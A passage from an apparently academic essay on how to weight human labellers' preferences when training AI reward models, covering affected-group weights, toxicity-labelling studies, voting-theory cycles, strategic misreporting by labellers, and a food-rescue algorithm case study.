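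For the eviction letter, standing covers whether the tenant, her children and the neighbours count. Measurement includes whether labellers say which letter would suit them or which is better overall. Aggregation includes the group weight and the choice between the Borda and Copeland voting rules. The categories overlap a little, since giving a group zero weight is the same as giving it no standing.

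Seth Baum argues that developers can't leave these decisions to the AI system, because they have to decide whose views it will learn from before it can learn anything. Democracies face the same problem. Women, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) takes up his point that methods for combining preferences seem unable to settle who has standing. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that combining people's views moves the need for moral judgement elsewhere, "often opaquely", rather than removing it.

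A written rule would at least make the judgement visible. It could cover four fairly clear cases:

- If a response concerns only the user's tastes or personal choices, no other group gets extra weight. This covers formatting and the letter to the suitor.
- If the user has recognised legal or professional power over someone, labellers in that person's position get extra weight. This covers tenants, employees and patients.
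- If a text speaks in a group's name, the group's members get extra weight.
- If a text describes a group but nobody is likely to act on it, the developer collects members' judgements separately before deciding on a weight.

The last case follows a modest use of the all-affected principle that Fung and Gray describe, in which harm to people who have no influence over a decision is a reason to investigate. The remedy may turn out to be something other than a vote. In the joke example, if members preferred B by eight to two while non-members preferred A by two to one, that would be a good reason to look more closely.

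A developer could apply most of this rule consistently, but not everyone would accept it. Favouring the tenant over the landlord is a moral choice, as is deciding that offence at someone else's wedding doesn't count. Lagerspetz observes that schemes for weighting votes assume people already agree on what the issues are, whose interests they affect, how strongly, and how to balance those interests fairly. In ordinary politics, people argue about these things. A landlords' association could accept every vote in the eviction example and still object to a rule that gives tenants six votes each.

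## Whether members of an affected group judge alike

Giving each tenant six votes changes the result only if tenants want a different letter from other people, and the result represents tenants' views only if most of them want the same letter. Tenants may want the same letter as other people, or they may disagree among themselves.

Let m be the share of members who prefer response B, n the share of non-members who do, and s the members' share of the total weight. B's share of the weighted vote is then

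n + s × (m − n).

In the joke example, 80% of members (m) and 33% of non-members (n) prefer B. A group weight of nine raises members' share of the total weight from 10% to 50%, which raises B's share from 38% to 57%. If members had preferred B at the same rate as non-members, m − n would be zero and no group weight would change B's share. If members had split evenly, extra weight would move B's share closer to 50% but never above it.

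### How members' labels differ from other people's

The most direct comparison comes from *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), which is based on ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Of these posts, 2,520 were machine-written statements from an existing collection, and the other 4,302 were produced by having GPT-4o write online conversations around those statements. The 828 labellers all lived in the United States. Three members of the group in question and three non-members rated each post from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

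Members' and non-members' labels differed on 27.5% of posts. In most of these disagreements, non-members called the post toxic and members didn't. This pattern held for posts about Black people and was strongest for posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. For posts about Asian people, members more often saw harm that non-members didn't. For the other three groups, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive about some of these groups, which leads non-members to overestimate the harm.

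Chance alone would produce some of the 27.5%. If each of the six labellers independently had a 75% chance of giving a post its more common label, whether or not they belonged to the group, the majorities of the two trios would still differ on 26% of posts. The direction of the disagreements is therefore better evidence of a group difference than their number, because random disagreements would go both ways equally often. Statistical tests on the ratings also found differences between members and non-members, though only weak ones for posts about Latinos and Mexicans.

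The labellers had to say whether a post would be toxic to the group it was about. Non-members were therefore guessing how members would react, and their extra caution may come from guessing wrong rather than from a different view of what people should be allowed to write. If so, ModelCitizens supports the argument from knowledge more than the argument from stakes.

Two studies from 2022 had already linked toxicity labels to who the labellers were. Goyal and co-authors, whose work Suvarna and colleagues cite, found that African American and LGBTQ+ labellers judged toxicity towards their own communities differently from other people. Sap and co-authors, according to *Beyond Consensus*, found that labellers' judgements of toxicity, including their judgements of African American English, correlated with their political and racial attitudes. Attitudes can differ widely among people of the same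 race, so the second finding was an early reason to doubt that group membership alone would predict someone's labels.

### When extra weight makes a chatbot less strict

In the joke example, giving members' preferences extra weight moved the chatbot away from a joke that most non-members accepted. ModelCitizens suggests that for several groups, the extra weight would often move the chatbot towards responses that most non-members reject.

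Suppose a member of the religious minority asks for a wedding toast that teases his own relatives about their customs. One response writes the toast and the other politely declines. Members prefer the toast by 8 to 2, but non-members prefer the refusal by 54 to 36 because they worry that the toast will offend members. If everyone counts equally, the refusal wins by 56 to 44. With a group weight of five, the toast wins by 76 to 64, and it would win with any weight above three. If a developer tried to protect the minority by always choosing the more cautious response, it would go against what most members prefer in this case.

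Whether members' labels loosen a system also depends on how strict it was before. Suvarna and colleagues found that Perspective API, a widely used program that scores how toxic a comment is, matched members' labels on only 58.6% of the test posts, and OpenAI's moderation tool matched them on only 63.6%. The mismatches were mostly posts that members considered toxic and the tools missed. Members' labels would therefore make both filters stricter on such posts, even though they are more lenient than non-members' labels.

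Posts that contain slurs seem to cause the reverse problem. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group use among themselves with affection or pride. The program Perspective API never gave a text containing the n-word a score below 0.40 out of 1 for attacking someone's identity. The average gap between this score and the share of Black labellers who wanted to flag the text was 0.42 when they assumed that the author was also Black, and 0.14 when they assumed that the author wasn't. For the three texts with the largest gaps under the first assumption, the program gave a high score but few or none of the labellers wanted to flag the text.

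### How far members agree with one another

Chance and colleagues were mainly interested in disagreement within each group. They chose 100 texts for each of three words: the n-word, the f-word (a slur against gay men that people also use against other queer people) and the b-word (a slur against women). Members of the targeted communities answered questions about each text, such as whether it used the word to insult someone and whether software should flag it as hate speech.

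The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. A negative score means people disagreed more often than chance would predict. Chance and colleagues treat a score of 0.80 as high.

| | f-word | n-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
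| Overall | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Flag it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Flag it if the author is not a member? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

Alpha can be converted into a split of votes to show what it means for a group weight. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally common overall and members split 80–20 on every text, two members would disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so alpha would be 1 − 0.32/0.50 = 0.36. In general, if the split is the same size on every text, the larger side's share is (1 + √alpha) / 2. The next table applies this formula to the joke example, where there are ten members and non-members favour A by thirty votes.

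| Alpha among members | Typical split | Group weight B needs to win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 80–20 | above 5 |
| 0.21 | 73–27 | above 6.5 |
| 0.15 | 69–31 | above 7.7 |
| 0.06 | 62–38 | above 12.2 |

The conversion is rough because some of the questions about slurs had more than two answers. But it shows that low agreement doesn't make a group weight useless, since 62% is still a majority. However, a developer who gives members thirteen votes each for that reason also multiplies the influence of the 38% who disagree.

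The team recruited a small, unusual sample through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are organisations for people who work on or study AI. Fifty-four people filled in the screening form and 21 finished the task. Six of them judged the n-word texts. The paper is inconsistent about the other two groups, reporting six people for the f-word and nine for the b-word in one place and the reverse in another. Its counts of missing answers fit nine for the b-word. With so few people, one unusual labeller can noticeably change alpha, and Chance and colleagues don't claim that their results apply more widely. But people who share a profession and an interest in content moderation ought to agree more than a whole community would, which makes their disagreement more striking.

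Some of that disagreement came from the posts themselves, which the labellers saw without the author's profile or the rest of the conversation. Two labellers gave opposite labels to a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment", because one took the phrase as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. A few posts used the f-word for cigarettes or the b-word for a dog. More context would probably have raised agreement on posts like these.

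Interviews with seven of the labellers suggest that their experiences also affected their judgements. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging to gay men. By that account, a program that treated all LGBTQ+ labellers as members of the affected group would give some of them extra weight on a word that belongs to others. The two interviewees who discussed the b-word had grown up hearing it mostly as an insult and came across its friendlier uses later, at college or on social media. They also thought older people used it mainly as an insult.

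Alpha can also understate agreement. The value of −0.06 for n-word texts by non-members does not necessarily mean that Black labellers often disagreed. If each of them flagged 95% of the texts and the exceptions fell at random, two of them would agree on about 90%, yet alpha would be zero because chance would produce that much agreement. Labellers' own inconsistency also lowers alpha. *Beyond Consensus* cites a 2025 finding that labellers gave inconsistent answers about a quarter of the time across four language tasks. At that rate, even two people with identical views would have an alpha of only about 0.5 on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

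Attempts to model public opinion also suggest that members of the same group hold different views. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models generate multiple perspectives within each demographic group. The resulting estimates were 8% to 26% closer to real distributions of opinion than those of an earlier method.

### Whether members agree more with each other than with outsiders

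People disagree about offensive content whatever group they belong to, so agreement among a group's members needs to be compared with their agreement with outsiders. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues had 637 people rate how harmful they found 1,000 AI-generated images made from provocative prompts. They recruited similar numbers from each of thirty combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by the members' agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means members agree with outsiders as much as with one another. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) gives the underlying figures for the broad groups.

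| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.238 | 0.243 | 0.98 |
| Women | 0.253 | 0.243 | 1.04 |
| White labellers | 0.268 | 0.252 | 1.06 |
| Black labellers | 0.257 | 0.230 | 1.12 |

Women agreed with other women barely more than with men. Black labellers were more distinct. Theirs was the only broad group whose ratio of agreement with each other to agreement with other labellers remained statistically significant after Rastogi and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Agreement was low everywhere partly because the team favoured images on which trained safety raters had disagreed, but that affects agreement both within and between groups.

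Narrower groups were sometimes much more cohesive. The ratio was 1.39 for Black labellers aged 18 to 27 and 1.30 for those aged 28 to 43, but only 1.06 for older Black labellers. A developer could make a group weight more representative by applying it only to young Black labellers instead of all Black labellers. But the result would be noisier because fewer labellers would have the extra weight, and older Black labellers would lose it even if a response affected them just as much.

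Agreement within a group is also a poor guide to how much weight its members' preferences deserve. *GRASP* (2023) measured agreement on whether chatbot conversations were safe and found that white men agreed with one another most and Asian women least. The white men agreed largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". A developer who gave more weight to groups whose members agreed would have favoured the people who saw the least harm.

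### Whether the difference comes from being affected

When members and non-members judge differently, the reason may have little to do with the content being about members. The 637 people who rated the images said how harmful they found each one themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analysed these answers and found that, on a scale from 0 to 4, men rated harm to others 0.36 points higher than harm to themselves. For women the difference was 0.22, mainly because they rated harm to themselves higher than men did.

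One explanation for the contrast between women and men is that many of the provocative images showed women, often in a sexual way. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing all 350 sexual or gender-related images, but the contrast fell only from 0.155 to 0.140. If ratings were spread evenly over the images, that implies a contrast of roughly 0.18 on the removed images and 0.14 on the rest. Removing the 200 images that depicted race or nationality likewise hardly changed the contrast between white and non-white labellers, which went from 0.071 to 0.074. The labellers showed no clear sign of being especially sensitive to images of people like themselves.

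This is awkward for a weight that applies only when a response concerns a group. If women are somewhat stricter about all images, giving them extra weight on gender-related images mostly brings in that general strictness. A developer could separate general strictness from judgments specific to the group's topics by also comparing members with non-members on unrelated prompts. If members prefer refusals 15 percentage points more often than other people on every other topic, and 20 points more often on prompts about their group, only five of the 20 points are specific to those prompts. The argument from special knowledge would then be weaker, but the argument from stakes would still support the weight, because it depends on how a response affects members and not on why they prefer another one.

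Experience may predict judgements of harm better than identity does. In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. People who had experienced more toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings, as did heavier users of social media. More educated people, men and liberals gave lower ratings. Race, sexual orientation and the importance of religion added too little to be included in the statistical model on their own, but race and sexual orientation did affect how strongly people reacted to prompts involving harm to children.

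All these traits together explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the model also allowed for combinations of traits. Features of the prompts explained 27%, partly because the prompts were chosen to range from harmless to clearly dangerous. A sample of 100 also includes few people from any one minority, so Li and colleagues could easily have missed real differences between groups. Still, a developer who wants to give more weight to labellers with experience of online abuse might do better to ask about it than to infer it from their race or religion.

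### Training on one group's feedback

Differences between labellers matter to users only if the trained model reflects them. Suvarna and colleagues trained the same small language model on three sets of labels to recognise toxic posts, then tested how often each version matched members' labels on 669 new posts.

| Training labels | Matched members' labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Non-members' | 72.3% |
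| Majority of members and non-members together | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labels at all, whichever group supplied them. Using members' labels instead of non-members' corrected about 19 more posts out of 669. Using members' labels alone instead of the combined labels corrected only about two more, which could easily be luck. Members supplied half of the combined ratings, so they already had as much total influence as a group weight of nine gives members in the joke example. Increasing their influence further brought almost no benefit in this test.

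Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, ran a similar experiment on models that answer prompts. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts, one of which asked why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid. The model had no safety training. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black labellers, and was 0.38 for both women and men.

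The team then trained seven models, each on the same amount of feedback from a single group. Models that learned from women's ratings gave less toxic answers than those that learned from men's, by about 3.5 percentage points. That difference is about a seventh of the total reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. Learning from liberals instead of conservatives, or from white instead of Black labellers, raised scores for emotional awareness by about five points. How the team combined the ratings mattered more than whose they were, since keeping every rating instead of the majority's reduced toxicity by a further 8.4 points.

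These results show that one group's feedback can change a chatbot, but not that the group prefers the changed chatbot. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and nobody asked women whether they preferred the answers of the models trained on women's ratings. In the results on race, Black labellers had given the original responses higher marks for emotional awareness than white labellers had, yet the models trained on Black labellers' feedback scored lower. Perhaps their feedback changed the models less because they were already satisfied. Or perhaps they judge emotional awareness differently from GPT-4o-mini, in which case they may not consider those models worse.

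*Population Fidelity* (2026) gives another reason to check with the group itself. It tested models fine-tuned for German or Mexican culture. The German versions represented Germany's population better than the original models in only 18 of 48 comparisons, and the Mexican versions represented Mexico's better in also only 18 of 48.

Women were stricter than men in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, but more lenient than non-members about posts on women in ModelCitizens. Besides using different content, Ali and colleagues asked whether a response was toxic, while ModelCitizens asked whether a post would be toxic to women. The second wording could lead men to overestimate women's reactions. If that explains the opposite results, a developer could reverse the effect of a group weight by rewording the instructions.

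### From toxicity labels to comparisons of responses

Most of this evidence concerns ratings of single texts, whereas a reward model learns from comparisons, and a group can rate more strictly without ranking anything differently. Suppose members rate the toxicity of joke A at 4 and joke B at 3, while non-members rate them at 3 and 2. If scores above 3 count as toxic, the two groups label joke A differently. But both think B is less toxic, so if toxicity is all they care about, both choose B, and weighting one group more heavily doesn't change which joke is preferred. The 27.5% in ModelCitizens could therefore overstate how often members and non-members would choose different responses.

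Strictness matters more when one response is a refusal, as with the wedding toast, because labellers have to decide whether the other response is acceptable at all. It also matters when they have to weigh offence against something else, such as how funny a joke is. People who agree about which joke is more hurtful may still disagree about whether the funnier one is worth the offence, and toxicity labels don't measure that. The ratings in PluriHarms are further from what a developer needs, since people judged the prompts without seeing any responses.

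The choice of labellers still matters when they compare responses instead of rating them. *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (2023) had different kinds of evaluators, including developers, judge the same chatbot conversations. Agreement between the groups rarely exceeded 0.5, with no obvious difference between ratings and comparisons. But these groups differed in their relation to the technology, not in whether the conversations affected them.

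None of these experiments had members and non-members of an affected group choose between the same pairs of chatbot responses. A developer could run that test before setting any weight. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as wide as the one over the joke (80% against 33%), it would need about 14 labellers from each group. For a gap of 45% against 33%, it would need about 270 from each. Pooling similar comparisons would reduce these numbers, but only if members differ from non-members in the same direction on all of them. If members are more lenient about teasing but stricter about slurs, the two differences could cancel out, and the developer would wrongly conclude that both groups want the same thing.

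## Whether the weighted rankings are consistent and honest

Even if a developer gives every group the right weight on every pair of responses, the results may not form a consistent ranking. Labellers may also answer dishonestly if they know that some people's answers count for more.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Majority voting can produce inconsistent results even without weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of three people who rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever option wins, two of the three people prefer another.

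The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other voting rule fully solves the problem. He asked for a rule that meets five conditions:

- It works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
- No single person always gets their way.
- The order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

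With three or more options, no voting rule meets all five of Arrow's conditions. Majority voting can produce cycles, and under the Borda count, which reward models roughly follow, the order of two options can depend on how people rank a third. Arrow's proof uses only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey compare people's gains and losses, which is why their stakes-weighted votes can avoid cycles.

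Group weights can also cause cycles, because the affected group may change from one pair of responses to the next. The same labeller's preference can then count for more in one pair than in another.

### Giving two groups the last word

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, found a similar conflict between individual rights and unanimous preferences. His example involves two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of the novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude's first choice is that nobody reads it, but he would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is that Prude reads it, but he would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

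Suppose each man has the last word on whether he reads the book or nobody does. Then Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the rankings form a cycle. Sen proved that any rule can produce such a cycle if it accepts all individual rankings, respects unanimous preferences and gives even two people the last word on one pair of options each.

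*A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) extends the result to groups, and to questions of fact as well as preference. In its example, half the members of a committee are experts on whether carbon emissions exceed a threshold, and the other half are experts on whether exceeding it would cause global warming. The first half say that emissions exceed the threshold, and the second half say that exceeding it would cause warming. If the committee defers to its experts on both questions, it should conclude that there will be warming. Yet every member rejects that conclusion, because each half disagrees with the other half's expert judgement.

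Dietrich and List prove that such a conflict is possible whenever two separate groups can each decide some question and the questions are logically connected, as comparisons among the same options are. A group can decide a question if it gets its way whenever all its members agree. In a pool of a hundred labellers, ten members have that power if their group weight is above nine, because they can outvote the other ninety. Smaller weights can still cause cycles, although the theorem doesn't apply to them.

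### A speech for dentists and accountants

In a made-up example, a user asks a chatbot for a speech to give at a joint dinner for dentists and accountants. Response A contains jokes about the accountants, B contains jokes about the dentists, and C contains no jokes. Fifty dentists and fifty accountants judge the responses, and the members of each profession agree with one another.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
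|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1: 50 dentists | A | B | C |
| Group 2: 50 accountants | C | A | B |

The dentists like jokes, especially about accountants. The accountants would prefer no jokes, but if there have to be some, they would rather be the target than see their guests teased.

The developer uses a group weight of six. The choice between B and C determines whether the speech teases dentists, so dentists get the extra weight. Accountants get it for the choice between A and C, and both groups get it for the choice between A and B.

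| Choice | Extra weight | Weighted votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | Both groups | 600 to 0 | A |
| B or C | Dentists | 300 to 50 | B |
| A or C | Accountants | 300 to 50 | C |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This is Sen's cycle, with the dentists as Lewd and the accountants as Prude. Because the groups are the same size, any group weight above one would produce this cycle.

Weights based on stakes would not produce this cycle. The accountants prefer C to A and A to B, so they lose more if B replaces C than if A does. The dentists prefer A to B and B to C, so they gain less if B replaces C than if A does. If the accountants have more at stake than the dentists in the choice between A and C, they must also have more at stake in the choice between B and C. The developer gave the dentists extra weight on B and C because B is about them, but the group a joke is about may not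 have the most at stake. A cycle like this one is a sign that the weights don't reflect stakes.

A defender of the weights could discount the accountants' dislike of jokes about dentists as a "nosy" preference, but would then have to discount it in the choice between A and B too. Without it, the accountants would presumably prefer the joke about dentists to the one about themselves, and the vote for A over B would no longer be unanimous. Dietrich and List mention this solution, which allows a group to overrule a unanimous preference if the motives behind it disregard other people's rights. They report that Sen also favoured putting rights above unanimity.

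Dietrich and List show that the conflict can also disappear if even one person defers to the others on questions that are theirs to decide, or has no opinion on them. A developer can't count on either attitude. It also wouldn't be enough for the accountants to answer "no preference" between B and C, because preferring C to A and A to B would still imply that they prefer C to B. They would have to abstain on A and B as well, and a simple count of the remaining votes would still put A first, because all the dentists prefer it to B.

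The last possibility is to give each group power only over questions that have no logical connection to the other groups' questions. Dietrich and List think such cases are rare. They are probably rare in AI development too, so Bachmann and colleagues' suggestion that groups' weights may need to change between stages carries a similar risk.

### What a reward model does with a cycle

A reward model gives each response one number, so it can't represent a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. Training instead finds the scores that fit all the comparisons best. The table gives the Bradley–Terry scores for the three speeches, with C set at zero and each pair counting equally.

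| | A | C | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 0.76 | 0 | −0.76 |
| Group weight of six | 0.19 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Each group has the last word | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A group weight of six leaves the order unchanged. The dentists won the weighted vote for B over C, and the accountants won theirs for C over A, but the reward model still scores C above B and A above C. The weighting only narrows the gap between A and B, from 1.51 to 0.38, although all hundred labellers prefer A to B. If each group alone decides its own comparison, all three responses get the same score. A chatbot that began equally likely to give any of them would then give B a third of the time.

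Near-copies can make this worse. Halpern and colleagues explain that a chatbot often writes the same answer in slightly different ways, and that adding these copies to the comparisons can change the scores. Suppose the labellers also judge a second joke-free speech and rank it level with C. With a group weight of six, B now beats both joke-free speeches and A loses to both. B's score rises to 0.22 and A's falls to −0.22, so B comes first and A last, although all hundred labellers prefer A to B.

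This could not happen with full data and freely chosen scores if each labeller had the same weight on every pair. Anyone who prefers B to C would also prefer A to C, so A would do at least as well as B against every other response.

A developer can't see the conflict from the scores, because a gap of 0.2 looks like a mild difference of opinion. They should therefore check the weighted votes for cycles before training the reward model.

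Another option is to train the chatbot on the pairwise results without first turning them into scores. Halpern and colleagues describe a method called a maximal lottery, which chooses among the responses at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery beats it on average. When some responses form a cycle, the lottery divides the probability among them, so the disagreement stays visible. For the original three speeches, a group weight of six gives A and B 29% each and C 41%. The chatbot would then give B in more than a quarter of cases, even though everyone prefers A to B. That couldn't happen if every pair had the same weights, so the lottery doesn't fix the problem with the weights.

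### One set of weights for each prompt

The obvious remedy is to choose the weights once for each prompt and use them for every pair of responses. For the speech, dentists and accountants would each get a weight of six, which is the same as counting everyone equally. A would beat B and tie with C, so there would be no cycle. But neither group would have extra say over jokes about itself, which was the purpose of the weights.

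Fixed weights don't prevent ordinary majority cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which three equal groups have the rankings XYZ, YZX and ZXY. If only the first group's weight is raised, the cycle continues until that weight exceeds two. The first group then outweighs the other two together and decides every pair.

The developer would also have to know every group that any possible response might affect. In the vote on the joke about a minority, B's win turned into a loss when thirty labellers from other religions also got a weight of six. With weights fixed for the whole prompt, adding a third response that jokes about those religions would also make B lose, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B. This goes against the idea behind Arrow's fifth condition.

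A chatbot can write responses that nobody predicted, so the developer can't realistically list every affected group in advance. A list long enough to be safe may cover everyone, which would bring back equal counting. A reasonable compromise is to base the weights on the prompt alone, such as giving tenants extra weight on any request for an eviction letter. The developer could then separately review any response that affects a group the prompt didn't suggest.

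### Exaggerated preferences

Labellers can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. In the earlier vote on three colours, red won the Borda count with seven pairwise preferences to blue's six. If two of blue's three supporters, who really rank red second, falsely put green second, red drops to five and blue wins. A labeller with a group weight of six who does this has the same effect as six ordinary labellers doing it.

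Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever other people report. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that neither maximin training nor a method that maximises total welfare is strategyproof. For example, suppose the method that maximises total welfare is used with two labellers, the first of whom cares only about humour and the second only about politeness. Response A scores ½ on each quality, while B scores ¾ on humour and zero on politeness. A has the higher total welfare, 1 against ¾. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike politeness as much as she likes humour, A's apparent total falls to ½ and B wins, which raises her own welfare from ½ to ¾.

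In the worst case, a single dishonest labeller can destroy almost all the welfare that training could have achieved. A strategyproof method, under which no labeller can gain by lying, prevents this, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that without further assumptions it can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare with k labellers, or 1% with a hundred. This follows from a classic theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose between two options fixed in advance. These are worst cases, and a contractor who judges a few hundred pairs without seeing anyone else's answers would find it hard to exploit them.

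Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a nearly strategyproof method. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature of a response, allows for uncertainty in those estimates, and takes the median across labellers. If five people's values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, and it stays 3 if the last person claims 100. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each labeller judges more pairs. The proof assumes that a response's value to each labeller is a weighted sum of known features, that training can vary those features independently, and that the comparisons cover the range of possible behaviour well. The second assumption is doubtful for a joke that is funny because it is insulting.

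A median also ignores the strength of sincere preferences. In the earlier example of a floor on harm, each member minded the hurtfulness of joke A far more than each non-member did, so if the developer averages everyone's values, B wins when the group weight is above 1.44. With a median, B wins only when the weight is above nine, at which point the members decide alone. The median limits exaggeration by reducing the influence of minorities with intense preferences, whom the weighting is supposed to help.

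Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a result that fits group weights better. Suppose the developer settles each choice between two responses by a separate vote that counts only which response each person prefers, not how strongly. If an extra vote for a response never hurts it and a unanimous choice always wins, nobody can gain by lying, because each vote affects only one choice, and voting for the response you prefer is always best there. The voting rule can differ from choice to choice, so the theorem allows group weights, even ones that change between pairs. It assumes that people's welfare is a weighted sum of fixed features and that the weights don't depend on what people report.

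However, separate votes produced the cycle among the three speeches. Borda avoids cycles by combining the comparisons into one ranking, but combining them also gave blue's supporters a reason to lie about green.

Wojtowicz and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF is strategyproof in the limit where labellers always choose the response they prefer, if the training prompts match those the chatbot later receives. When their choices are partly random, labellers can gain by exaggerating their preferences. Someone who slightly prefers A might honestly choose it 60% of the time, but can move the chatbot further towards A by choosing it every time. This seems fairly harmless, since it exaggerates the strength of a preference without reversing it.

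### False claims of membership

Neither result covers people who lie about belonging to a group. In the work by Kleine Buening and colleagues, labellers can misreport only their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the designer sets everyone's weight before seeing any reports. That assumption fails if a weight depends on what a labeller says about her religion or illness, because her statement is itself a report.

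Labellers have an incentive to lie about belonging to the affected group, because claiming membership gives their votes more weight and can only help the response they prefer. In the vote on the joke, B leads by 78 to 72 when members have a weight of six. If two of the sixty non-members who prefer A claim to be members, A wins by 82 to 78. If all ninety non-members claim membership, the weighting has no effect, and A wins by the original margin of 62 to 38. If only some people lie, the weighting gives them more influence at the expense of honest labellers.

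Checking the votes for suspicious answers wouldn't solve this. Two of the ten real members also prefer A, so if two false members join the group, a developer who removed every member who chose A would remove two real members along with the two false ones, and would make the group look unanimous when it isn't. Asking for proof of membership would work better in some cases, but it would increase the risks to labellers' privacy and safety.

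A developer could ask labellers which groups they belong to before showing them any prompts, which would make it harder to invent a membership for a particular dispute. But labellers could still claim to belong to every group on the list. Giving each person a fixed total weight to divide among prompts, as Goodin and Tanasoca propose for voters, would discourage such claims because extra influence on one topic would mean less on others, though it would do little to stop someone who cares about only one topic.

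## Who may set the weights

In the vote on the joke about a minority, B wins only if a member's judgement counts more than five times as much as a non-member's. Whoever sets the group weight therefore decides whether B wins, even if every labeller answers honestly. The choice could fall to the people with an interest in the result, the operator of the system, or the company that trains the model.

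### When the people involved choose

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue uses volunteer drivers to take surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. Each dispatcher had to place more than a hundred donations on a busy day. Dispatchers often did what was convenient, so 70% of the donations went to a fifth of the organisations. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year spent helping the charity's staff, donors, recipient organisations and volunteers design an algorithm to recommend where each donation should go.

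Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in poverty, distance and other factors. A program used these choices to model the participant's priorities. Participants could also write their own scoring rules and keep whichever version they thought represented them better. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. A dispatcher still made the final decision.

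Lee and colleagues then asked how much each group should count. All but one participant thought this should depend on the group's role, and the team used the average of their answers.

| Group | Models | Share if each model had one vote | Share participants chose | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
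| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

A staff member's preferences counted about five times as much as those of someone from a recipient organisation and eight times as much as a donor's. Thirteen of fifteen participants gave staff the largest share, because staff run the food donation service and know it best. Fourteen put donors last or tied for last. The donors agreed, since their part ends when the food leaves the building.

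These reasons have more to do with knowledge and responsibility than with stakes. The people who eat the food presumably had the most at stake, but they had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people knew little about how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them instead, although one of the eight worked at an animal shelter. These employees also got a smaller share of the vote than they would have had with one vote per model. Letting stakeholders choose the weights doesn't guarantee extra weight for the people a decision affects most.

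The team tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all. The index was 68 under the dispatchers and 42 under the algorithm. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. Food also went to somewhat poorer areas, and the median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5.

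It is hard to know how much the weights contributed, because the team compared the algorithm with the dispatchers and with random choice (which had a Gini index of 32), but not with a version that gave everyone one vote. The weights may have mattered little, since all four groups favoured short trips and needy recipients.

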